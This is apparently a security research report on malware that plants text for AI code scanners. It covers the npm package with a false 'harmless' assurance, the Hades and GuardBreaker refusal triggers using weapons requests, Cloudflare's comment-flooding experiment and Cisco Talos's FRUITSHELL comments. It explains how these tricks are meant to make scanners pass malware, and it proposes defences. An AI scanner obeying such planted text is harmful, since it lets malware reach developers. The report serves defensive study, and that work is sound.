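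Koi put total downloads at almost 17,000, and The Hacker News gave 18,988. Infosecurity Magazine reported Koi's figure as "installs" of version 1.2.1, but npm's counts cover all versions and include downloads by mirrors and security scanners. The number of people who lost passwords is therefore unknown and probably much lower.

### A sighting, with no known effect

The case is a sighting by the grades used here. The publisher stole secrets from strangers, so a real attacker used the technique. Koi said it didn't know whether the sentence had fooled any tool.

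The package's long survival doesn't show that the sentence worked, because npm had left the package up even though one version was already in a public database. ITPro reports that npm began automatically scanning new uploads only after a worm attack in May 2026. No AI scanner is known to have examined version 1.2.1 and cleared it.

The trick backfired in the one documented encounter with an AI scanner, where the sentence led Koi's scanner to flag the package. Koi sells this scanner and trains it to look for such text, so other scanners may react differently. Thornton's experiments suggest that such false assurances would have little effect on most models.

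To confirm that the sentence affected a scanner, someone would need logs showing that a scanner in real use cleared version 1.2.1, and a rerun of that scanner with the sentence removed. A scanner that flagged 1.1.6 but cleared 1.2.1 would be a good lead, since Koi describes the malicious behaviour as identical. The two versions may still differ in other ways.

Snyk's record lists the package's exploit maturity as "Attacked". This label applies to the whole package and isn't evidence that the message to scanners worked.

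### How to query malicious-package records

OpenSSF's *malicious packages* is a public collection of reports on malicious packages from several registries. When Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) announced it, the collection held over 15,000 reports from Package Analysis, the security company Checkmarx and GitHub. OSV republishes the reports under identifiers that begin with "MAL-".

Each report is a small structured file in the OSV format, which was originally designed for ordinary vulnerabilities. It lists the registry, the package, the affected versions, and the sources of the report with their dates. A free-text field explains why the package is considered malicious.

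Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, explains how to search the records. A program sends OSV the package's name, registry and version, for example:

```json
{
  "version": "1.2.1",
  "package": {
    "name": "eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2",
    "ecosystem": "npm"
  }
}
```

Before December 2025, this query would have found nothing, because the record covered only version 1.1.6. Without the version line, OSV returns every record for the package, so the search would have found that one. A team should search by name alone before adopting an unfamiliar package.

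The version matters more for a well-known package. Attackers compromised two releases of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and a search by name alone would return the record of that compromise even to people running a safe release. Version numbers are also easy to mistype. Douglas's sample query uses axios 1.4.1, but later in the post he gives the compromised release as 1.14.1, so anyone who copied the query would check the wrong one.

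Most teams don't need to write their own queries. OSV-Scanner, a free program, can read a project's lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package the project uses. Its GitHub Actions version checks each pull request and fails if the change adds a package that OSV lists as malicious. If there is a match, GitHub's advice in the record is to treat the computer as fully compromised and to replace all its passwords and keys from a different computer.

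Douglas also recommends waiting at least three days before installing a new release, because most malicious packages have a record by then. This is an easy precaution, but it wouldn't have helped with version 1.2.1, which had no record until December 2025. Such gaps still occur. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023, and *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that some of the threats had no advisory.

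### Why the record didn't mention the message

The simplest explanation is that version 1.1.6 may not have contained the sentence. Koi reported it only in 1.2.1, which the record didn't cover.

Package Analysis would probably have missed the sentence addressed to the scanner. It runs packages in an isolated environment and monitors what they do, and a sentence the program never uses doesn't affect its behaviour. The entry's only stated reason for listing the package is that it contacted a domain associated with malicious activity. That was enough to warn users, but it's of little use to someone studying attacks on AI scanners.

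The format has no standard field for a trick aimed at a scanner, so a contributor has to describe one in the free text. Brown and Harush Kadouri hoped to add attack classifications to the format, and technical clues such as the addresses that malware contacts.

GitHub's addition in December 2025 widened the range of versions, but its text is general advice about infected computers, so anyone searching OSV for this technique would still miss the package. Copies of a record can be even more out of date. CIRCL's *mal-2024-1019* (2024) still shows the original entry with its single version.

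Some newer records are more informative. OSV's *MAL-2026-10087* (2026), on the package eslint-plus, includes an Amazon scanner's description of how the installation script starts a hidden process and downloads further instructions. OpenSSF also accepts updates to existing reports, subject to review (*How to contribute*), so a team that finds a message to AI scanners can submit it for inclusion in the record.

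For now, these records are good for checking whether a package is dangerous but poor for discovering new techniques. Research blogs by companies that inspect packages are better for that, though most of those companies also sell scanners.

### Attack, research or test?

The eslint case is fairly easy to classify because the package stole secrets. A package that Socket reported in 2026 is harder to classify. According to Socket's *npm Package Uses Prompt Injection and Token Flooding to Disrupt AI Malware Scanners*, it combined prompt injection with refusal triggers, large amounts of text and obfuscated (deliberately hard to read) JavaScript.

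Similar tricks have appeared in malware. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes refusal triggers in the Hades packages. The flooding may be the most effective part, since Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that volume worked better than deceptive comments.

Socket uses "disrupt" in its headline and "tests" in its summary. Both words could describe either an attacker preparing a campaign or a researcher measuring how scanners respond. Almost anyone can publish a package on npm, so finding a technique there is weak evidence of the publisher's intentions, even though people often describe such a technique as "in the wild".

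The table lists evidence that would help to decide, with the most useful first.

| Evidence | Points to an attack | Points to research | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code takes | Passwords, keys or files | Nothing, or only a signal that it ran | An attacker may add the harmful part later |
| What the publisher does next | Releases new versions after detection | Explains the test, warns those affected and removes the package | An attacker may claim to be a researcher once caught |
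| Links to other packages | Shares servers or accounts with known malware | Shares them with a known research project | Both groups copy public code |
| Who is likely to install it | People looking for a popular package or a company's internal one | Few people, because the name is obscure or says it is a test | Researchers also use misleading names |

The data that a package takes is the best evidence of whether it is an experiment or a real attack, because a researcher rarely needs real passwords. A package only has to send back a random code to show that it has run on someone's computer. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes such an experiment by a group called Pandex, which found 237 outdated or mistaken references in files that companies publish for AI agents. Pandex created packages that contacted its server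 when an agent ran them, and the first contact came after four minutes.

Those packages would look suspicious to anyone who saw them only in a registry. They imitated software that a company had recommended, ran on other people's machines and contacted an outside server. They are recognisable as research because Pandex explained them publicly. The group also found that someone had already used the same trick with real malware, so a technique can appear in both research and real attacks.

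Code that gathers only basic information is harder to judge. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (May 2026) described packages that collected details about developers' machines and copied the naming of companies' internal packages. Penetration testers use similar methods with permission. Microsoft attributed the packages to a "threat actor" who used three aliases, but a team that found only one of the packages might reasonably have been unsure whether it was an attack or an authorized test.

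A package that does nothing except test scanners could still come from an attacker, because attackers also test their own work. Socket found that the SANDWORM_MODE worm had some features switched off, including a routine to delete the user's files, and took this as a sign that the attacker was still developing it. The Hacker News reports that four related packages contained no malicious features at all, so someone who had found only those four could easily have dismissed them as harmless. Amazon warned in August 2026 that threat actors "are beginning to probe AI-based code systems" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

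Another possible motive is protest. The maintainer of jqwik, the Java library with an instruction for AI agents to delete code, was already known for criticising generative AI. Jacobs reports in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* that the maintainer hid the instruction from people watching the program's output and explained it in the documentation only after a user complained. He doesn't appear to have wanted to steal anything, but an agent that obeyed could have destroyed someone's work.

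A record in the OpenSSF collection doesn't prove that a package was part of a real attack, because the collection also covers security-testing tools and protest software. Similar names don't prove that two packages are linked. OSV's *MAL-2024-54* (2024) lists a malicious package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts, without the final "2", six weeks before the first entry for the package that Koi studied. The same person may have published both, but there is no known evidence for this.

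By these tests, hamburgerisland was an attacker. The package took every environment variable, the publisher released new versions after the first detection, and no one is known to have claimed it was research. Even if it had started as an experiment, collecting strangers' passwords would have justified treating it as an attack.

Before grading the package in Socket's report, a team should check what the code takes and what is known about the publisher. Until then, the cautious entry is "published on npm, intent and effect unknown". Evidence of theft or a link to known malware would make the package a sighting. If the publisher turns out to be a researcher, the package would still need evidence that the tricks worked to count as a lab result or proof of concept.

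The team can test its own scanner without waiting for the answer. One test is to take a harmless file with a flaw that the scanner reliably reports, add a very large amount of ordinary text and run the scanner again. If the file is too long for the model to read in full, the scanner should report an error or send the file to a person, not return "no findings".

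## Malware that provokes AI refusals: Hades and GuardBreaker

Between June and September 2026, security companies reported refusal triggers in malware from two groups of attackers. One group was behind Hades, a wave of malicious Python packages. The other, the Russia-aligned UAC-0099, put the trigger in a script it used against a target in Ukraine. JFrog, which sells tools for securing software packages, gave several AI products a file from the same campaign as Hades, and some of them refused to analyse it.

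### The Hades packages

Hades was a branch of Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that steal developers' passwords and access keys and use them to publish more infected packages. On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) described the preceding wave, Miasma, in which attackers altered more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat npm packages.

Hades moved to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The Hacker News (2026), citing Socket, reported 37 malicious wheels (the files from which Python installs a package) across 19 packages. SC Media dates Socket's first report to Sunday, 7 June. The next day, Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* added 23 package versions to the count, bringing the total to 60 infected versions of 37 packages. Some of the added versions belonged to real bioinformatics libraries, while others had names such as "rsquests", a misspelling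 of the popular library requests. The figure 37 therefore refers to wheels in the first report and packages in the second.

In the first packages, a small file ran whenever Python started. It downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run the main malware, _index.js. This file stole passwords and keys from developers' computers and from the servers that build and release software. It began with a long comment that had no effect on the program and was apparently meant for AI scanners.

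Security companies disagree about what the comment was meant to do. Socket describes fake system instructions together with material likely to trigger a model's safety rules. StepSecurity (2026), which also published on 8 June, describes an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Both companies list six of the same packages in the same versions, so they were probably reading the same text. Tom's Hardware's description is closer to Socket's. It says the comment tells the model that it has no safety rules and then asks for biological and nuclear weapons.

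One comment could well contain both a false instruction and a refusal trigger. A team should test its scanner against both, because a pipeline that handles refusals correctly can still accept a false "clean" verdict.

The companies also differ on how the malware started in the bioinformatics packages. StepSecurity found the starting code in an ordinary Python file, whereas Socket found it in a compiled extension, where a scanner that reads only Python source would miss it. Both published on the day of the attack, so a team should check for later corrections before writing a detection rule based on either account.

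Zscaler (2026) lists AI-scanner evasion as a feature of the Hades packages on PyPI but not of two earlier waves. But the file that JFrog tested came from npm, so the problem concerns JavaScript developers as well as Python developers.

StepSecurity found that the worm also searched projects for the settings of 14 AI agents and coding tools and planted instructions or commands there. One target was the file that holds a project's custom instructions for Copilot. If the altered file reaches a pull request, the risk depends heavily on which branch Copilot reads its instructions from.

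### UAC-0099 and its nuclear-weapons comment

UAC-0099 has been active since at least mid-2022, according to *UAC-0099 Is Now Hiding Malware Inside a Fake Notepad++ Plugin* (Paganini, 2026). One of its tools is MATCHBOIL, a loader (a program that installs further malware). Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) described MATCHBOIL in *“Court Summons” Phishing Lure Used in Cyberattacks on Ukrainian Government* (2025), a report on attacks against government agencies and defence companies.

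CERT-UA published another advisory on the group in July 2026. *New malware campaign exploiting “Notepad++” identified* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's response team, describes the same campaign. A phishing email led the victim to a ZIP archive, and the attackers disguised malware as a plugin for the text editor Notepad++. Paganini adds that one loader sabotaged itself if run without the right arguments, which makes it harder to study.

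The security company ESET then found a refusal trigger in one of the group's scripts and named the technique GuardBreaker. ESET published its full article in September, but it had announced the finding on X by 31 August, when Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) quoted the post. The script was written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, and was designed to download and install MATCHBOIL. A comment in it asked for help making a nuclear weapon.

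ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) interprets the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That would fit the group's habit of watching for analysts, since its malware in other recent attacks checked whether the analysis programs IDA and Wireshark were running. But adding a comment takes little effort, so the attackers may have done it without knowing anything about the target's scanner.

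It isn't clear whether UAC-0099 copied the idea from Hades. RBC-Ukraine reported on 2 September that other groups, including pro-Russian ones, had adopted such methods after the source code of Shai-Hulud leaked in May. The leak is a weak explanation, since Zscaler's comparison suggests that the trick was added only in Hades, in June. UAC-0099 could have read about it in the June news coverage or thought of it independently.

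| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Report on the Miasma wave in Red Hat's npm packages | Microsoft |
| 7 June | First report on Hades, with 37 malicious wheels | Socket, as dated by SC Media |
| 8 June | Two descriptions of the comment aimed at AI scanners | Socket, StepSecurity |
| 15 June | JFrog's test of a file from the campaign | JFrog |
| July | Advisory on UAC-0099's fake Notepad++ plugin | CERT-UA, as reported by Paganini |
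| By 31 August | Announcement of GuardBreaker on X | ESET, as quoted by Help Net Security |
| 10 September | Full article on GuardBreaker | ESET |

### How a refusal becomes a pass

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) gives JFrog's explanation of the failure. Many AI products have a guardrail, a separate safety layer that checks the model's input and output. If the guardrail detects a forbidden subject, it cuts off the response and returns a refusal. The model may have been able to recognise the malware, but the user never sees its analysis.

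JFrog's researchers saw that, in some responses, the model had already begun to identify the suspicious code and the planted text when the guardrail removed the unfinished analysis and replaced it with a refusal. A more capable model would not necessarily help, because the guardrail caused the failure.

An automated pipeline may miss a refusal that a user would see in a chat window. Suppose a program prompts a model to list the problems in a file, counts them and blocks the file if the count is above zero. A refusal lists no problems, so the count is zero, as it would be for a harmless file. This can happen without anyone deciding that a refusal means "safe", because the program can only block the file or allow it.

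ESET says the aim is to make the scanner stop before it reaches the malicious code. That is accurate for an agent that reads a file piece by piece. Cohen points out that many scanners submit the whole file at once, so a trigger on the last line can work as well as one on the first. Skipping the opening comment is therefore not a reliable defence.

### JFrog's test

JFrog tested AI models with one npm package file from the Shai-Hulud campaign. The file began with text made to look like classified weapons documents, followed by obfuscated malware. The researchers submitted it through chatbots, directly through APIs (the interfaces that other software uses), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and through Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer.

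| Model and access | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, every way tried, including Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini, through the API | Blocked |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Found the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen, run locally | Found the malware and the planted text |

The two Gemini results are the most useful for a team choosing how to test its scanner, because they show that the team has to test the connection its pipeline uses. A developer who tried the file in Gemini's chatbot would have concluded that Gemini could handle it, but a scanner that called Gemini through the API would have got no answer.

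JFrog tested only one file, which can't produce a success rate like those Cisco Talos measured. Cohen names the products but doesn't give the model versions or the number of runs. Cohen also warns that the results depended on particular settings and will change as vendors adjust their guardrails.

A bigger gap in the experiment is that Cohen reports no run of the same file without the planted text. He says guardrails can react to malware as well as to weapons, so Claude and Gemini's API might have blocked the file because of the malicious code alone. The weapons text is the more obvious explanation, especially since the attackers wrote it to provoke refusals, but we can't tell from the published results which caused the block. If malware alone can cause a refusal, a pipeline that passes refused files is even more vulnerable, because attackers don't need to plant any text.

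Under the grades used in this report, the test is a proof of concept against the general Claude and Gemini products. It doesn't cover commercial scanners built on such models, and the scanner makers may have arranged different safety settings.

### No known victim

Hades and GuardBreaker are both sightings, since the people who wrote the text were distributing real malware. In JFrog's test, some products gave no answer when given a file from one of those attackers. That is more evidence than most sightings have, but there is no known case of a victim's scanner letting malware through because of a refusal. Socket says that the comment can cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines" but is "not a magical bypass" of detection by fixed rules.

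Some defences appear to have worked. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded six packages in under a minute and that the company quarantined all six within half an hour. The attackers used Bun for the uploads instead of the usual Python tools, which Endor Labs calls an immediate red flag. Text inside the file could not have hidden that clue, so Endor Labs' success doesn't show how a scanner that relied entirely on a language model would have done.

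Socket also published its AI scanner's correct analysis of langchain-core-mcp, another package in the wave. That package did not include _index.js, the file with the planted comment, so the analysis doesn't show whether the trick would work on the scanner.

Successful attacks would be hard to find in public reports, because those come from companies that caught the malware. But a team that keeps its model's raw responses can look up its June 2026 scans of the package versions that Socket listed and check whether the model answered. Vulnerability databases can help with package names. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-585* (2026) covers the package spateo-release and links to the reports by Endor Labs and StepSecurity. It also lists a second identifier for the same package, MAL-2026-5278, so the two identifiers count as one case.

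Anyone who finds an infected computer this way should disconnect it before cancelling its GitHub keys. StepSecurity found that the worm installs a service that tries to delete the user's files when the stolen key stops working.

### Where the news coverage came from

The coverage makes the evidence look broader than it is. Of seven news items and blog posts on Hades, five relied on Socket for their account of the malware: those by The Hacker News, SC Media, Tom's Hardware, Schneier (*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, 2026) and Report (*Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems*, 2026). CSO Online's *Meet Hades* (2026) used StepSecurity's research and an outside comment. Only SecurityWeek combined findings from several companies (Socket, StepSecurity and Endor Labs).

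Help Net Security, RBC-Ukraine, Xakep (2026) and ITmedia (2026) all relied on ESET for the GuardBreaker finding, and ThreatCluster's *UAC-0099 Uses GuardBreaker to Evade AI Malware Detection* (2026) grouped several outlets' stories about it, so all of these count as one piece of evidence. ITmedia's article appeared on 23 October, almost two months after ESET's post, and a reader who saw that article before ESET's post could have mistaken it for news of a new attack.

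Some claims became stronger as news outlets repeated them. Tom's Hardware mentioned that a user on X had asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the Hades file and had received a "Chat paused" message, but it called this "by no means scientific". The same day, the Azerbaijani news agency Report cited Tom's Hardware but said that researchers had seen Claude stop "during testing". Three days later, JFrog published its test, which found that Claude did block a similar file. Report's claim was therefore roughly right, but the article it cited had not supported it.

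RBC-Ukraine stated that the GuardBreaker technique makes models refuse and leaves the malware unnoticed, whereas ESET had described only what the attackers were trying to do. A team that graded the technique from the RBC-Ukraine article would probably have recorded a confirmed effect, although ESET's article supports only a sighting.

### Treating a refusal as an unfinished scan

The fix is fairly simple because the pipeline only needs a third outcome besides "problems found" and "no problems found". It doesn't have to stop the model from refusing.

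| What comes back from the model | Pipeline with two outcomes | Pipeline with a third outcome, "not analysed" |
|---|---|---|
| A list of problems | Blocks the file | Blocks the file |
| A complete report with no problems | Passes the file | Passes the file to any remaining checks |
| A refusal | May pass the file | Holds the file |
| Nothing, or half a response | May pass the file | Holds the file |
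| Text in the wrong format | May pass the file | Holds the file |

Software can often recognise a blocked response from a status field that the API returns, but a model may also write its refusal as ordinary text with a normal status. It is safer to pass a file only when the software has received a complete report in the expected format. Even then, an attacker may have planted a fake report, so a clean result should not be the only check.

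Cohen recommends sending a refused file to static analysis (which examines code without running it), a sandbox or a person. ITmedia reports similar advice from ESET, which says a company should find out what happens when its tool refuses or can't finish, treat missing output as a reason for further checks, and never rely on a single language model to decide whether code is safe.

Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that some other layers of defence can be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells such layers, but JFrog's sample supports his claim. The package was described as containing only type definitions, yet it ran a script on installation, executed a large obfuscated string and depended on Bun for no obvious reason. A few fixed rules could have flagged all of this without processing the planted text.

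A second model is a sensible backup, since ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all finished the analysis in JFrog's test. It should come from a different vendor or run locally, because Claude blocked the file no matter how the researchers submitted it.

Cohen's advice to mark the file clearly as data, not instructions, is less certain to help here. It may well stop a model from obeying a planted order. But if the guardrail checks everything in the input, as Cohen says, it will still process the weapons text inside the marked section. He reports no test of this defence. Stripping comments before the scan would have removed the text in both Hades and GuardBreaker, but an attacker could put it in an unused variable, as the publisher of the eslint package did with its message.

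Holding every refused file creates delays and extra work. ESET warns that attackers could deliberately steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay. Some harmless files will also cause refusals, perhaps including security tools or biology software that mentions dangerous organisms. A team can limit the extra work by running the automated checks first and asking a person to look only at files that remain unclear. Cohen suggests treating text written to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign, which would move files containing it to the front of the queue.

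A team can test all this without any attack text. In a test copy of the pipeline, it can replace the model's response with a fixed refusal, then with an empty response, and check what happens to the file each time. Customers of a commercial scanner usually can't do this, so they should ask the vendor how a refusal appears in the results and whether their own software can tell it apart from a clean scan.

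## Measuring attacks found in use: Cloudflare and Cisco Talos

Sightings and lab results seldom concern the same technique. But in 2026, Cloudflare and Cisco Talos each started from messages they had found in attackers' code and tried to measure what such messages do to language models. Cloudflare runs websites and small programs for customers on its worldwide network, and Cisco Talos is the threat research group of the networking company Cisco.

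### Cloudflare's "Notice to AI"

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its servers. Some people abuse the service for phishing pages or for proxies that disguise internet traffic, so Cloudflare audits the code automatically. In March 2026, while investigating a surge of proxy scripts, its threat intelligence team found one with thousands of lines of comments headed "Notice to AI". The comments told AI reviewers, in languages including Spanish, Croatian and Estonian, that the script was legitimate and harmless.

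This counts as a sighting, though a mild one, because running a forbidden proxy is less serious than stealing passwords. Cloudflare doesn't describe any script that its auditor cleared because of such a notice.

The team first tested similar notices on short extracts of code, in 2,700 calls to language models. Most of the cheaper models became more likely to flag the code when the extract had one block of comments at the top. The team then ran a larger experiment, because a real auditor sees the whole script and attackers sometimes scatter their comments.

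Cloudflare took 100 scripts that its production blocking rules had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for proxies. A program made 23 variants of each script by inserting 1 to 1,000 comments, in five languages, at random points between statements. Seven models then judged whether each variant was malicious. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, so its customers can't look up the one they use. It calls the three flagship models "frontier" and the four faster, cheaper ones "non-frontier".

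| Model | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 20 comments | Detected, 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Cloudflare describes a "U-curve", in which a few comments reduce detection and many restore it. Only the first non-frontier model closely fits that description. The third lost a few points and did not recover them, and the other five did no worse with 20 comments than with none. For most models, the comments either had no effect or backfired, which is close to Thornton's null result.

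Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but seven models, 100 scripts and 23 variants make only 16,100. Eight models would make exactly 18,400. Cloudflare also counts 789 valid judgements of the unmodified scripts, though seven models judging each script once could produce only 700. The totals may include a model left out of the table, or Cloudflare may have repeated some runs. Neither would change the overall findings much, but the discrepancy matters to anyone recalculating the averages.

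### Comments or file size?

Cloudflare's most quotable result is about the share of the file that the comments take up. The figures below are for the English comments, and Cloudflare gives none for shares between 10% and 25%.

| Comments as a share of the file | Valid judgements | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 283 | 97.9% |
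| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

Cloudflare calls the range below 1% the "bypass zone" and concludes that the comments work best when subtle. In its view, they expose the attacker above 25%.

The trouble with this reading is that the size of a file largely determines which row it falls into. Suppose each comment is 500 bytes long. Twenty comments would make up 9% of a 100 KB script but only 0.3% of a 3 MB script. With 1,000 comments, the shares would be 83% and 14%. Large files therefore crowd into the "under 1%" row and can hardly reach the bottom two, whatever the comments do to the model. And the models missed most of the large files even without comments:

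| File size | Scripts | Detected, no comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The overall detection rate, weighted by the number of scripts, is 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. If a small amount of comment text really cut detection by 14 points, some of that drop should appear in these overall rates.

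The mix of file sizes could account for the whole drop. Without comments, the models detected 17.6% of the scripts over 3 MB, which make up a third of the collection, and about 91% of the others. If the large scripts made up 51% of the judgements in the "under 1%" row, detection there would be 53.3% even if the comments had no effect. The 99% at the other end is no stronger evidence that the comments had an effect, because the models detected 96% of the scripts under 500 KB without any comments.

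Cloudflare's report only partly separates the two effects. Its size table compares scripts of similar size. With 20 comments, the models made roughly a dozen more detections among the smallest scripts and a dozen fewer among the largest. The comments may make a model more suspicious when it can see the malicious code and less suspicious when it can't. But Cloudflare doesn't say how much the verdicts vary between identical runs, so both of these small shifts could be noise. The size table also averages over all the models, and the model table averages over all the sizes. A table broken down by both model and size, or a count of the scripts whose verdict changed, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

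The first non-frontier model's fall from 90% to 67% is harder to dismiss, because the model judged the same 100 scripts each time. But the 90% was already strange. This model had the smallest context window, 376 KB, so it could read at most an eighth of any script over 3 MB. Yet if the rate covers the whole collection, it must have flagged at least 23 of those 33 scripts to reach 90%, while the average model flagged about six. It may have been prone to calling scripts malicious. Cloudflare reports no tests on harmless scripts, so a good detector and one that flags almost everything would get the same score.

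### What the large files show

The low detection rate in large files is the strongest result in the study. The often-quoted range of 12% to 18% spans the three comment levels in the size table, not different models. Files over 3 MB account for about four-fifths of the misses on the unmodified scripts.

However, two problems may be causing these misses. The largest context window was 2.8 MB, so no model saw any file over 3 MB in full, and the malicious code may have been in the part that the software cut off. Cloudflare thinks that models also overlook a few malicious lines among thousands of harmless ones when the whole file fits. That is plausible, but there is less evidence for it, because only 13 scripts were between 500 KB and 3 MB, and these were also too long for at least one of the models. The large scripts may also differ from the small ones in ways other than length, since Cloudflare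 didn't create them by padding small scripts.

A team can fairly easily deal with the first problem by having its pipeline compare the length of each file with the length of what it sent to the model, and treat any file it had to cut as not fully analysed. For the second, Cloudflare suggests separating known library code from the developer's own code, so that the model can focus on the developer's code. An attacker could hide something in a modified copy of a library, so the pipeline should first check that the copy is identical to the official one.

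All 33 large scripts had already triggered Cloudflare's blocking rules, which shows that other defences could catch what the models missed. It also means the experiment includes no scripts that got past every defence.

### Other results from the Cloudflare study

At 1,000 comments, the language they were written in affected some models' detection rates. Russian comments raised detection by the third non-frontier model from 68% to 82%, and Cloudflare says the model treated them as signs of social engineering. Estonian comments produced slightly lower detection than English ones in five of the seven models. Cloudflare also claims that the second frontier model was biased against Chinese and Arabic, but the detection rates it reports, 69% and 67%, are too close to the 68% for English to support that claim.

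At the same volume, two frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from the table of comment shares, so the 98.9% in the bottom row is the detection rate among usable answers. A pipeline that passes a file when it gets no usable answer would have a lower detection rate.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis and calls this "highly effective". For the first non-frontier model, this would presumably restore the original 90% detection rate. The second model detected 91% of the scripts with 1,000 comments but only 65% without them, so removing the comments would remove its best clue. A pipeline can avoid this by using a fixed rule to find messages to AI tools and recording any matches before it removes the comments.

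The scripts that Cloudflare found in March contained thousands of repetitive lines, while the experiment used comments that a program had inserted at random places. If the experiment's results also apply to those scripts, the people using them had chosen the version most likely to get them caught.

### FRUITSHELL and its copies

Cisco Talos looked at more attackers over a longer period. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) tracks messages to AI tools in 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The samples belong to four families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. A family can consist of many nearly identical files, so the 84 samples may not come from 84 separate attacks or attackers.

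FRUITSHELL, the oldest, is a short script for PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its variables have names such as "apple" and "banana". In two comment lines at the top, its developer tells AI tools that they needn't analyse the file and that it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so.

Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts in the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus engines. Talos attributes the nine scripts to at least four actors. None is a version of FRUITSHELL, so these actors copied the comment without the rest of the program. ROZESHELL, a collection of scripts that uses the comment, is much more advanced than FRUITSHELL.

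The comment may have begun as teaching material. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text of this kind to a named instructor in red teaming (authorised test attacks). The text then appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack. It is probably the FRUITSHELL comment, since Fetterman links to a copy of the script in a public GitHub repository. If so, the original would be closer to research than to an attack, and the sightings would start when people used it as malware.

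The copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because pasting in two lines takes almost no effort and an attacker may never find out whether the lines helped. Nine is probably an undercount, because a search for identical wording misses everyone who rewrote the comment.

Some early examples are hard to classify. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes a sample containing a string apparently written for an AI, which someone uploaded to VirusTotal from the Netherlands in June 2025. Parts of the program didn't work, and it printed information about the computer instead of sending it to an operator, as malware normally would. Check Point thought it might be a test or an early experiment. Under the rules used for the npm packages, the cautious choice is to record it as "intent unknown".

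### What a 35% success rate means

Talos also tested how well the techniques work. According to Fetterman, the best ones steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

The 35% figure is for the best technique, so the typical one did worse. Picking the best of several results also tends to overstate its success rate, because chance usually helped it come out on top. A result "in the attacker's favour" could be a milder warning or an incomplete analysis, as well as a verdict that the malware was clean. To compare the figure with Cloudflare's, a team needs to know what Talos counted as success, which models it used, and how often the same files got a favourable result without the message. In Cloudflare's tests, models missed a third of the malicious scripts that contained no message.

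If the message really does succeed in 35% of runs, the risk depends on how many packages the attacker publishes and how many times the defender scans each file. An attacker who publishes five packages, each scanned once, would have an 88% chance of fooling at least one scan. A defender who scans each file three times and holds it if any scan raises an alarm would be fooled only about 4% of the time. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one model on one file probably aren't, so the real benefit of scanning three times is smaller. Using a different model for each scan should help more.

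### Is the text always detectable?

Fetterman argues that a message to an AI tool must always be plain text and is therefore always detectable. The argument has some merit. Attackers usually encrypt or scramble the parts of a program they want to hide, but a message can't influence a model that can't read it. UAC-0099's GuardBreaker comment is consistent with this, since the attackers left it in plain view, as ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity points out.

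But the message only has to be readable when it reaches the model. Many analysis pipelines unpack files and decode strings before passing them to a model, and an AI agent may do the decoding itself. A rule that searches only the original file would miss a message that becomes readable after these steps.

The samples can't settle the question either. Talos searches for text addressed to AI tools, so its collection consists largely of malware whose text a search can find. A well-hidden message would be less likely to get into the collection.

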